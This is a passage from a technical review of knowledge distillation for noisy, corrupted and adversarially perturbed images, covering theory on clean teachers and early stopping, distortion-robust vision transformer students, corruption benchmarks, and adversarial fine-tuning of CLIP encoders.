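- the student's hidden layer is wide enough to represent the best solution;
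- the teacher gives exactly the right answer on every clean training input.

The loss with the teacher and the loss without it then have the same minimum. If the columns of $X'$ are the noisy inputs and those of $Y$ the correct answers, both students end up multiplying their input by

$$W=YX'^{\top}(X'X'^{\top})^{-1},$$

which is ordinary least squares. The teacher's weights don't appear in the formula. Predicting the teacher's features by least squares and then applying the teacher's last layer gives the same answers as predicting the labels by least squares directly. Hong and colleagues prove that this still holds when the teacher is nonlinear. A teacher that had learned from millions of examples would therefore leave such a student exactly where a teacher that had merely memorised the student's own training set would.

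Lopez-Paz and colleagues found almost no gain from a clean teacher in their simulation, which fits this pattern because it had more examples than numbers per input and a linear rule to learn. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the simulation, because the students learned to classify from soft targets instead of matching features.

Theorem 1 covers the opposite case, in which the input has more numbers than there are training examples. This is common with images, as even a 200 by 200 colour photograph contains 120,000 numbers. Many different sets of weights then fit the training data equally well, and the result depends on which set the training happens to find. The theorem is about two-layer linear networks trained with squared error and infinitely small gradient steps. Both students start from weights of size at most $\delta$, the inputs and noise come from continuous distributions, and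 the teacher has the lowest possible error on the clean versions of the training inputs. Training has to reach a global minimum, with weights that stay bounded along the way. Under these and some milder technical conditions,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big\|W^{\text{labels}}(t)-W^{\text{teacher}}(t)\big\|\le C\delta,$$

where $W(t)$ is the product of a student's two layers after training time $t$ and $C$ doesn't depend on $\delta$. The smaller the starting weights, the closer together the two students finish.

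The proof relies on the fact that each step of gradient descent changes the first layer only in directions that the noisy training inputs span. Adding the teacher's term to the loss adds no new directions. Only one best fit lies in those directions, so both students reach it, apart from small effects left over from their starting weights.

A small example shows what goes wrong there. Each input has two numbers, and the correct answer is $b$ times the first. The only training example is $(1,0)$, which noise turns into $(1,0.5)$. A student trained on the label, with weights that start near zero, learns the weights $(0.8b,\,0.4b)$. These give the correct answer on the noisy input, since $0.8b+0.5\times0.4b=b$, but they put half as much weight on the irrelevant second number as on the first. A teacher whose hidden feature is $a$ times the first number sets a target of $a$ for the same noisy input,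 and a student that fits this target exactly learns weights in the same two-to-one ratio. On new inputs with the variances of the earlier example, both students have an error of $0.40b^2$, twice the lowest possible.

Both theorems describe where training ends, but developers can use early stopping, which ends training when the error on separate validation data is lowest. In the tiny example, stopping at 80% of the final weights lowers the error to $0.36b^2$. The teacher contributes nothing to that improvement, because a single example leaves only one direction to move in. With many examples and many hidden neurons, the two losses lead to the same solution by different paths, so stopping early can produce a better student with one loss than with the other. This is plausibly because the teacher's features guide every hidden neuron separately, whereas a label gives one target for the whole network.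 The student may then get close to a good solution before it begins to fit the noise in individual examples. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) describes a similar order of learning, in which gradient descent with early stopping fits wrong labels more slowly than correct ones.

Hong and colleagues tested by experiment whether stopping early makes the teacher useful, which the theorems don't prove. They used two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden neurons and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Inputs had 500 numbers, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the teacher's output served as the correct answer. They tried many values of $\lambda$ and recorded each student's test error throughout training. The error was always lowest before the end of training. Students trained with the teacher and stopped at their best point had lower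 test error than both the students that continued to zero training loss and the early-stopped students trained on labels alone.

The experiment somewhat overstates how much the teacher helps. The researchers used the test error to pick both the stopping point and $\lambda$ for the student with a teacher, but only the stopping point for the student trained on labels. The teacher was also right by definition, which makes it better than any teacher developers can train.

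### When teacher and student see the same input

*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) found that training to the end works very well. It analysed a linear classifier that learns from the soft targets of another linear classifier when both receive the same clean input. If the teacher's weights are $w_*$, its soft target for $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-w_*\cdot x})$. This probability determines $w_*\cdot x$, so each training example gives one exact equation for the teacher's weights. If the input has $d$ numbers, there are $d$ unknown weights, and $d$ examples are enough to determine them.

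Phuong and Lampert proved that gradient descent, run to convergence, recovers the teacher's weights exactly with $d$ examples. Hard labels would show only which side of the boundary each example is on, so the weights would remain uncertain however many examples there were. With fewer than $d$ examples, the student finds the closest approximation to the teacher's weights within the span of the training inputs, and adding an example never moves it further from them. *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (2020) later tightened their error bound and extended it to wide networks that behave almost linearly.

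Hong and colleagues read this earlier work as implying that early stopping is unnecessary and might even do harm, the opposite of their own advice. The two results are compatible because the students solve different equations. When the student receives the same input as the teacher, the equation is $w\cdot x=w_*\cdot x$, and the teacher's weights satisfy it for every example. When the student's input is noisy, the equation becomes $w\cdot(x+\epsilon)=w_*\cdot x$, and any weights that satisfy it for the whole training set have adapted to the particular noise in that set. Without noise, the student in the tiny example would have received $(1,0)$ and learned $(b,0)$, which is exactly right.

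*Knowledge distillation* (2021) found the same-input pattern in large image classifiers. The teacher and student received the same randomly altered view of each photograph, and training ran far longer than is usual with labels. The student's accuracy eventually reached that of a teacher that needed much more compute. Some views were heavily distorted, but because the teacher received them too, the student never had to reproduce an answer that depended on details missing from its own input.

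### How much the teacher must know

Hong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, to test how good the teacher has to be. The teacher and student were both ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. The researchers measured the teacher's knowledge by the number of clean labelled photographs per class in its training set. They trained every network from scratch with early stopping and averaged the results of five runs.

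In the first experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and a teacher counted as helpful if it cut the student's test error by at least 2% in relative terms. When the student had very few noisy photographs, no teacher helped, however many clean ones it had been trained on. Hong and colleagues suggest that such a student cannot extract any pattern from its data, so good features do not help it. With more noisy photographs, a sufficiently trained teacher did help, but the teacher needed more training as the student's training set grew, because the student could learn more from its own data. With very many noisy photographs, the teacher again made little difference.

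The second experiment fixed the student's share at 320 noisy photographs per class and asked for a relative improvement of 4%. The researchers increased the teacher's training set in steps of 100 photographs per class until it met this standard:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean photographs per class the teacher needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 500 |
| 0.4 | 700 |
| 0.5 | 800 |

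Under the lightest noise, a teacher could help even with fewer photographs than the student had, but under the heaviest noise it needed two and a half times as many as the student. Heavier noise hides more of the pattern in the student's photographs, so the teacher's features have to be clearer.

In the lower rows, some of the benefit may come from the teacher's additional labelled data and not from its clean view. A teacher with 800 photographs per class has learned from at least 480 that the student never receives, and Hong and colleagues compare only with a student trained on its own 320. Developers who own 800 clean labelled photographs per class could add noise to all of them and train the student on those directly. The experiments also required only small improvements, and recorded whether each teacher achieved them, not the largest gain.

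In the speech experiments, by contrast, the teacher's advantage grew as the researchers added more pairs. The results differ because every CIFAR-10 photograph had a label, so the student without a teacher also gained from each new photograph, whereas most of the extra speech recordings had no transcript.

Language models similarly lose the benefit of a teacher when training data is plentiful, although in their case the teacher and student are given the same text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that students trained on a large amount of text with the best choice of teacher did no better than models trained on the same amount without one, and that students with a less suitable teacher did worse.

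A more knowledgeable teacher doesn't always produce a better student, either. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) found that students with too little capacity can't imitate a fully trained teacher, and it got better results by stopping the teacher's training early. *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (2022) gave the teacher additional inputs that the student lacked. In its linear model, adding the most predictive inputs did not produce the best student, because they also made the student's weight estimates less stable.

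### Teachers that are equally accurate but not equally useful

Hong and colleagues tested whether a student learns more easily from a teacher's individual features than from sums of them, much as a shopper learns prices more easily from itemised receipts than from totals. They built a teacher with 20,000 hidden ReLU neurons and random weights, and again defined its output as the correct answer. They then added the neurons' outputs in groups of $g$ and trained the student to match only the group sums. The teacher's final answer was the same for every group size, so all versions of the teacher were perfectly accurate and differed only in how finely they divided the calculation.

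Larger groups raised test error, except when the student had very few examples. A student trained on labels alone would do equally well whatever the grouping, because the labels don't depend on it. A teacher's test error is therefore an incomplete guide to its value for training.

Theorem 3 gives a mathematical version for a linear problem. The input has $d$ numbers, of which only $s$ matter, and the correct answer is $\beta^*\cdot x$. Each hidden neuron of the teacher computes one relevant product $\beta^*_jx_j$, and the student's training targets are sums of $g$ of these products. If four inputs matter and $g=2$, the targets are $\beta^*_1x_1+\beta^*_2x_2$ and $\beta^*_3x_3+\beta^*_4x_4$, while a label would give only the total of all four. The student is trained without labels, and its second layer is a fixed copy of the teacher's. Training also includes a LASSO penalty on the absolute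 size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero and so helps reduce the effect of irrelevant inputs.

With noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ on each input, and provided the irrelevant inputs don't resemble the relevant ones too closely, a number of examples on the order of $g^2\log d$ is enough to bring the student's error, with high probability, to the order of

$$\frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2\,\|\beta^*\|^2}{1+\sigma_\epsilon^2}.$$

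This is the lowest error any linear student can reach, up to a constant factor. For one input and a noise variance of 0.25, it equals the $0.2b^2$ from the earlier example. The number of examples required depends on the group size but not on $s$, the number of inputs that matter. According to the standard theory of LASSO, a student that learns from labels needs at least on the order of $s$ examples.

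Hong and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation with groups of one. Each input had $d$ numbers, with $d$ between 500 and 4,000, and one in 20 of them mattered. The student had $5\log d$ examples. For the largest problem, in which 200 numbers matter, that is about 41 examples if the logarithm is natural. The error of the student with a teacher stayed close to the best possible, while the error of the student trained on labels grew rapidly with $d$. The comparison favors the student with a teacher, which in the largest problem receives 200 correct numbers for each example, while the other receives one.

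Real networks rarely divide their work so neatly, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of a "unit of knowledge" is partly arbitrary. *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation* (2023) offers a measure that doesn't require one. It collects the training targets in a list $Y$ and uses a matrix $K$, which records how similar each pair of inputs is from the student's point of view. The complexity of the targets is

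$$Y^\top K^{-1}Y.$$

The value is low when inputs that the student treats as similar have similar targets, and low values go with better bounds on the student's test error. A teacher's features could therefore be simple for one student and complex for another. The measure was developed for teachers and students that share an input, but the formula also allows $K$ to be computed from noisy inputs.

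### How far the findings reach

Hong and colleagues deliberately kept their experiments simple. They used Gaussian noise that affects only the inputs, gave the teacher and student identical architectures, and did not study blur, missing words or deliberate attacks. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) has a somewhat similar result for attacks, in which a good teacher keeps the student from steadily memorising noise over a limited stretch of training. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) derives more general limits on how far a student's test performance can differ from its teacher's, but does not treat noisy inputs separately.

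The advice to stop early is easy to follow, and most developers already choose the version of a model that does best on validation data. The claim that a teacher becomes redundant at the end of training is harder to extend to current systems. Theorem 1 requires the student to start from very small weights, but Li and colleagues started their speech student as a full copy of the teacher, and pretrained image encoders also start with features learned from large image collections. Gradient descent never changes the part of a linear student's first layer that lies outside the directions of its training inputs. A pretrained student would keep that part throughout training, so the proof no longer guarantees that the two students end up the same. Theorem 2 doesn't depend on the starting weights, but it requires a linear student and at least as many examples as there are numbers in the input.

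## Image encoders trained to recover what a damaged picture showed

Hong and colleagues' first theorem doesn't cover a student that starts as a full copy of a pretrained teacher. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) trained such students in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*. The teacher and student both began as DINO, an image encoder trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. The student learned to turn a badly damaged photograph into the embedding that the frozen teacher produced for the clean version.

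Alexis and colleagues used three kinds of damage, each at two strengths. Masking turned a random 75% or 90% of the pixels black. Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Blur spread each pixel over its neighbours with a standard deviation of 5 or 9 pixels, in pictures 224 pixels wide.

A good deal of information survives in heavily damaged pictures because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Masking 90% of a square of 16 by 16 pixels leaves about 26 of the 256, which is enough to estimate the square's average colour. Averaging over all 256 pixels reduces noise of 0.5 per pixel to about 0.03 (ignoring the cut-off at black and white). Blur removes the texture of fur and feathers but keeps large shapes.

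### What the student matches

DINO is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches, here 196 of 16 by 16 pixels, and computes an embedding for each. Another embedding represents the whole image. It combines information from all the patches through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each patch contributes. Several "attention heads" compute separate sets of weights in parallel.

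The student has to match the teacher on all of these. With $h$ for the whole-image embedding, $h^p$ for that of patch $p$, $A^k$ for the attention weights of head $k$, and subscripts $S$ and $T$ for student and teacher, the three losses are

$$L_{\text{image}}=\|h_S-h_T\|^2,\qquad L_{\text{patch}}=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\|h^p_S-h^p_T\|^2,$$

$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(A^k_T/2)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(A^k_S/2)\big),$$

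and training minimises $L_{\text{image}}+L_{\text{patch}}+50\,L_{\text{attn}}$. The first loss preserves what the picture shows overall, and the second preserves what is where. The third trains the student to draw on the same regions as the teacher, such as the dog and not the lawn. All three come from the last layer.

Alexis and colleagues gave the attention loss a weight of 50 because its values are much smaller than those of the other losses. They may be small because the formula applies a softmax at a temperature of 2 to attention weights that already lie between 0 and 1, which makes them nearly equal. If the teacher put all its attention on one patch, that patch would get 0.8% of the softened distribution and each of the others 0.5%.

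This training requires no labels. The student trained for 25 passes over ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with about 130,000 training photographs in 100 classes. Alexis and colleagues then fine-tuned it on damaged pictures with correct labels.

### Matching features or restoring pixels

The more obvious approach, repairing the picture and passing it to an ordinary encoder, requires a restorer to predict all 150,528 numbers in a colour picture of this size, including the values for blades of grass that have no bearing on whether the animal is a dog. A restorer trained on squared error produces the average of all the originals that fit the damaged picture, which is blurry. The embeddings of those originals may be nearly identical, which would give the student a much clearer target.

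*Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations* (Ravula, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of feature matching for damaged pictures and compared it with restoration. Its method, Contrastive Inversion, starts both teacher and student from CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. At a noise level of 0.5, a classifier using the student's embeddings was 76.2% accurate on ImageNet-100, compared with 27.6% for removing the noise with a classical filter and then using a classifier trained on clean pictures. With 90% of pixels missing, accuracy was 83.0% for the student and 20.4% for a method that filled in the gaps.

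The comparison is biased in favor of feature matching. The filter long predates modern restorers, and the gap-filling method fits a fresh network to each damaged picture without having learned from any others. The classifier used with these methods had not been trained on restored pictures, which contain odd smears, whereas the student's classifier had been trained on damaged ones. A fair test would pair a current restorer with a classifier trained on its output, but neither Ravula and colleagues nor Alexis and colleagues ran one.

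Ravula and colleagues removed one of these advantages in another experiment. They trained a classifier on the teacher's embeddings of clean pictures and attached it, unchanged, to the student. It scored 70.5% at a noise level of 0.5 and 78.1% with 90% of pixels missing, about five points below a classifier trained on damaged pictures. The student's embeddings are therefore close enough to the teacher's that programs built for the original encoder can work with the student, with some loss of accuracy.

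Contrastive Inversion uses a different loss from the squared distances above. For a batch of $N$ pictures, with $S_i$ for the student's embedding of damaged picture $i$ and $R_j$ for the teacher's embedding of clean picture $j$, all scaled to length one, it minimises

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(S_i\cdot R_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(S_i\cdot R_j/\tau)}.$$

This is the cross-entropy for picking the right original out of the batch of 256 pictures. The student's embedding has to be close to that of its own original and far from those of the others. With the temperature $\tau$ set to 0.1, an original with a similarity of 0.8 counts $e^2$, or 7.4, times as much as one with 0.6, so the loss depends mostly on the pictures that are easiest to confuse. In a test with 90% to 99% of pixels missing, squared distance alone did worse than the contrastive loss.

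Ravula and colleagues' condition for perfect recovery on the training pictures under squared distance is that pictures that look the same after damage must share an embedding. This is also the condition under which the fixed part of the loss vanishes. For the contrastive loss, they also assume that the teacher spreads its embeddings out as evenly as possible. Two different photographs almost never produce exactly the same damaged picture, so any ordinary training set meets the first condition, but meeting it guarantees nothing about new pictures.

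### Results against fine-tuning and Contrastive Inversion

With 90% of pixels missing, Ravula and colleagues' student network reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for a network of the same size that they had fine-tuned on damaged pictures. The student was also more accurate in seven of eight settings when its classifier used only a tenth of the labels. But the other network had been trained only on ImageNet, while the student's teacher, CLIP, had been trained on a vastly larger collection. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of learning from a teacher that saw clean pictures from the benefit of CLIP's larger training set.

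Alexis and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. Their supervised network also started as DINO and then trained on the damaged pictures with labels, which is noise augmentation. They tested each network on the kind and strength of damage it had trained on. These are accuracies on ImageNet-100:

| Damage | Supervised fine-tuning | Contrastive Inversion | Alexis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of pixels masked | 82.90% | **86.27%** | 85.41% |
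| 90% of pixels masked | 78.26% | **83.92%** | 81.94% |
| Noise of 0.3 | 87.48% | 83.04% | **88.77%** |
| Noise of 0.5 | 82.56% | 77.49% | **84.64%** |
| Blur of 5 pixels | 87.46% | 84.72% | **89.11%** |
| Blur of 9 pixels | 80.08% | 78.68% | **83.94%** |

The student with a clean teacher made 10 to 19% fewer errors than the supervised network, and the gain for each kind of damage was larger when the damage was stronger. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the student had made 25 passes over damaged pictures before fine-tuning. A comparison with a supervised network given the same total amount of training would have settled this.

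Contrastive Inversion scored highest in both masking settings, by 0.9 and 2.0 points. Under noise and blur, it scored lower than even plain fine-tuning of DINO. Because it uses CLIP and an older type of network, the table compares whole systems and doesn't show which loss is better. Alexis and colleagues credit DINO's features for much of their success. The obvious next experiment would be to train DINO with the contrastive loss.

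They also fine-tuned the encoders on other collections of pictures, with the strongest version of each kind of damage. Their method came first on all five. The results differed most on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training photographs, and CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images in which the task is to spot tumours:

| Collection and damage | Supervised fine-tuning | Contrastive Inversion | Alexis and colleagues |
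|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, masked | 69.51% | 86.90% | 90.99% |
| STL-10, noise | 79.95% | 78.58% | 92.11% |
| STL-10, blur | 86.22% | 80.17% | 90.35% |
| CAMELYON17, masked | 56.20% | 55.84% | 76.03% |
| CAMELYON17, noise | 55.86% | 62.27% | 65.24% |
| CAMELYON17, blur | 59.73% | 73.88% | 74.77% |

On blurred pictures from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labelled training examples, the lead over supervised fine-tuning was only 1.1 points (97.02% to 95.91%). This fits the earlier finding that a teacher matters less when the student has plenty of labels. When Alexis and colleagues varied the share of ImageNet-100 labels, the advantage was also greatest at the smallest shares, and with 5 to 10% of the labels their student came close to a supervised network trained with all of them.

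If half the images in CAMELYON17 show tumours, the supervised network's scores there are little better than guessing. A shortage of labels doesn't explain these scores, since the dataset has over 450,000 images. The images come from five medical centres and look nothing like those in ImageNet, and Alexis and colleagues see the results as evidence that their training carries over to unfamiliar subjects.

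Matching the whole-image embedding, one of the three losses, achieved 72 to 90% of the full method's gain over supervised fine-tuning on its own. It scored 81.21% with 90% masking, 84.05% with the stronger noise and 83.56% with the stronger blur. Adding the patch loss brought another 0.2 to 0.6 points. Adding the attention loss to these two brought 0.1 to 0.2 more, which is no larger than the variation between random draws of the noise or mask, so a developer who wants a simpler version could drop the attention maps and lose almost nothing.

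### One encoder for one kind of damage

Every score above comes from an encoder tested on the kind of damage it was trained on. Alexis and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each kind, which they call a limitation. Their students still outperformed the supervised network when the same kind of damage was stronger than in training. Ravula and colleagues found the same for students trained with 50% to 95% of pixels missing and tested with up to 99% missing.

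A kind of distortion that was absent from training is a much harder test. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. Each network beat human observers at the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The reverse was also true, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

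Training on more kinds of distortion still left the networks poor at recognising images with unfamiliar noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on eight kinds of images, including blurred, rotated and low-contrast ones, and left out only uniform noise. For another, they left out only salt-and-pepper noise. Both networks did well on everything they had trained on, but they scored 11 to 14% on the noise left out of their training. Random guessing would score 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

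These networks had no clean teacher and no pretraining, so their failure doesn't prove that an encoder like Alexis and colleagues' would fail the same way. But turning random pixels black is the "pepper" half of salt-and-pepper noise, so an encoder trained on masked pictures may be no better prepared for Gaussian noise than Geirhos and colleagues' network was for uniform noise. Ravula and colleagues concluded that their method needs some prior knowledge of the type of damage, because matching the teacher becomes much harder when the type varies drastically.

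A developer who knows what will damage the images, such as dead pixels in the camera or a lens that is always slightly out of focus, can therefore train the encoder on that specific fault. A developer who expects several faults should include them all in training and test the encoder on each one separately.

### Preparing for damage nobody has listed

ImageNet-C, the standard test of Hendrycks and Dietterich, measures how a classifier copes with unfamiliar damage. Researchers are supposed to keep its 15 corruptions out of their training data. The usual score divides a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an early image network, and averages the results:

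$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac1{15}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^5E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}},$$

where $E_{c,s}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The division stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the much more accurate ResNet networks had hardly improved on AlexNet in relative robustness, meaning how much accuracy they lost to corruption. A typical error rate of 22% on clean ImageNet pictures rose to 64% on ImageNet-C.

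*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019), an early success, trained models on photographs altered in many harmless ways rather than trying to guess the damage. The program makes three copies of a photograph and applies one to three random operations to each, such as rotating it or reducing the number of shades. It blends the copies in random proportions, then blends the result with the original to keep the picture recognisable. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded every operation that resembled a test corruption, including all noise and blur.

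The network processes the original and two such blends, and a consistency loss pulls its three output distributions $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ towards their mean $M$:

$$\ell(p_0,y)+\lambda\cdot\tfrac13\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)\big].$$

AugMix, which uses no frozen teacher, cut the average error across four types of network from 29.0% to 12.5% on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and from 55.6% to 38.3% on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures. So training can carry over to new kinds of damage if it doesn't let the network get used to a few fixed distortions.

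Later researchers worried that methods had become too well suited to ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. Wang and colleagues list several newer tests, including one built from the ten corruptions that look least like them and another that combines corruptions in pairs. In their comparison of popular encoders, larger models and training sets brought negligible gains in robustness for the extra computation.

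### Measuring which damage matters

Everyday photographs are more often compressed or clumsily edited than heavily noisy or 90% masked. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how nine such everyday changes affect six large encoders: four versions of CLIP and two of DINO v2, Meta's successor to DINO. They applied each change to each picture at five strengths and computed the smallest ball that encloses all the embeddings. The ball's radius is 0 if the change doesn't affect the embedding, and at most 1.

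They also measured the loss of accuracy for the best classifier from each family. These are the drops on ImageNet, in percentage points, averaged over the strengths:

| Edit | CLIP (68.4% on clean pictures) | DINO v2 (86.6% on clean pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 |
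| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The noise here was at most 0.10, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 used by Alexis and colleagues. At such ordinary strengths DINO v2 loses little, and special training for contrast or light noise would hardly be worthwhile. Training for blur and frost would be more useful. On food photographs, frost lowered CLIP's score by 12.7 points and DINO v2's by 9.1. Larger models were not reliably more stable, since the larger DINO v2 was more stable than the smaller one but the larger CLIP models were mostly less stable than the smaller ones.

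The ball's radius can be measured without labels, and across the nine edits its average correlated with the loss of accuracy at 0.89 to 0.94. A developer could therefore apply various kinds of damage to unlabelled pictures, see which kinds scatter an encoder's embeddings most, and train on those.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP to resist JPEG compression. With $f$ for the original encoder, $f'$ for the new one and $x'$ for the compressed picture, they minimised the average of

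$$-\cos\big(f'(x),f'(x')\big)-\lambda\cos\big(f(x),f'(x)\big).$$

The first term rewards consistency, and the second keeps the embeddings of clean pictures where they were. Without the second term, the radius shrank to 0.01, which is nearly perfect consistency, but only because the encoder had learned to give almost every picture the same embedding. Accuracy on clean pictures fell to 0.16%, barely above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. With $\lambda=1$, the radius fell from 0.084 to 0.06 and accuracy stayed at 67.99%. The paper does not report accuracy on compressed pictures after this training, which could have risen by at most about three points.

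Alexis and colleagues' frozen teacher prevents this collapse, but their student never trains on clean pictures. A system that receives both clean and damaged pictures would need to train the student on clean ones too, or keep the original encoder for them.

### Robustness that appears early and fades

Most of these methods repair a finished encoder. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead compared a network's internal features on clean and corrupted versions of the same pictures throughout training. In the first layers, which respond to edges and textures, the two sets of features were most alike early in training and then drifted apart. AugMix narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted performance in the deeper layers but left the first layers almost as fragile as before.

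Yang and colleagues tried two remedies that use no corrupted pictures. One freezes the first layers early in training while the rest continue to learn. The other resets the first layers to an earlier saved state partway through training, then lets them change only slowly. Freezing raised a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting raised it to 43.1%.

The gains often come with losses elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues added resetting to AugMix, mCE improved from 71.7% to 68.9% on ImageNet-C but worsened from 74.0% to 75.1% on the set of dissimilar corruptions, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 76.1% to 74.1%. Freezing did not reduce AugMix's clean accuracy, but it improved mCE by less than a point on each test.

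Their explanation is that the first layers learn something robust and later lose it. One of their own results doesn't fit this explanation well. On a smaller network, freezing worked slightly better the earlier it happened, even at the very start, when the layers still had their random initial weights and had learned nothing to preserve. Part of the benefit may come from preventing the first layers from adapting to fine detail, which noise and blur destroy first.

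Early stopping, which helped Hong and colleagues' students, stops training every layer at once. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that different layers may have different best stopping points, so a fully trained encoder may not be the best starting point for the student in clean-to-noisy training. Alexis and colleagues start from a fully trained encoder and update all its layers, but set targets only for the last one. Resetting the student's first layers to an early checkpoint would be easy to try if one was saved, but Yang and colleagues tested their remedies only in ordinary training, without a clean teacher.

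## Image encoders trained against deliberate attacks

The light Gaussian noise in Liu and colleagues' tests lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by only a few points. An attacker who knows the model can do far more harm with a change too small to notice. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues found in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) that changing each pixel value by at most 2/255, or about 0.8% of the range from black to white, cuts the accuracy of another version of CLIP from 76.4% to 0.0%.

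### Why an attack does more harm than noise of the same size

A classifier that only adds up weighted inputs is enough to show the difference. Let its score be $\sum_i w_ix_i$, and let the attacker change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The worst change moves every input in the direction of its weight's sign, so that all the small shifts add up:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\sum_i w_i\delta_i=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

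If coin tosses decide the sign of each change instead, most of the shifts cancel. The total then has a mean of zero and a typical size of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the weights. With $n$ equal weights, the worst case is $\sqrt n$ times the typical random one. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the ratio is about 388. For random changes to shift the score as far as an attack of 2/255, they would have to be about three times as large as the whole range from black to white.

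Unequal weights lower the ratio, which falls to 1 if a single input has all the weight. Real networks aren't linear, but many are close to linear over changes this small.

### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest loss when every training input has received its worst permitted change:

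$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single value. Noise augmentation uses the same formula but replaces the maximum with an average over random changes.

Training alternates between the two parts. The program holds the weights fixed while it searches for a harmful change, then holds that change fixed while it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. For the linear score above, one step of size $\varepsilon$ finds the exact maximum. For a network, even many steps find only a good candidate, and each step takes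 about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

No practical search is certain to find the worst change, so measured accuracy under attack is always an upper bound on the true figure. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* that a published defence called TGA-ZSR scored 37.93% against PGD, averaged over 14 image datasets. It scored 0.07% against AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, with the same limit of 1/255.

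### The clean embedding as the target

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a picture, a program compares its embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the particular classes.

The first method for making CLIP's image encoder resist attacks, TeCoA, used adversarial training with class labels in such sentences. The encoder then did poorly on classes outside its training set. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) replaced the labels with a clean teacher. Its method, FARE, minimises

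$$\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|g_0(x_i)-g(x_i+\delta_i)\big\|^2,$$

where $g_0$ is the original encoder, which stays frozen, and $g$ is the student, which starts as a copy of it. This is the whole-image loss that Alexis and colleagues used, except that the damage is the worst within a limit and not a random draw. It requires no labels or captions.

The formula also keeps the embeddings of clean pictures close to the teacher's. Making no change is one of the permitted changes, so if a picture's worst attacked embedding is at distance $r$ from the teacher's embedding, the student's clean embedding is also within $r$ of the teacher's. The student's clean and attacked embeddings are then at most $2r$ apart. Liu and colleagues needed a separate term to keep their encoder from giving every picture the same embedding, but here a single term both prevents this and keeps the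 clean and attacked embeddings close together.

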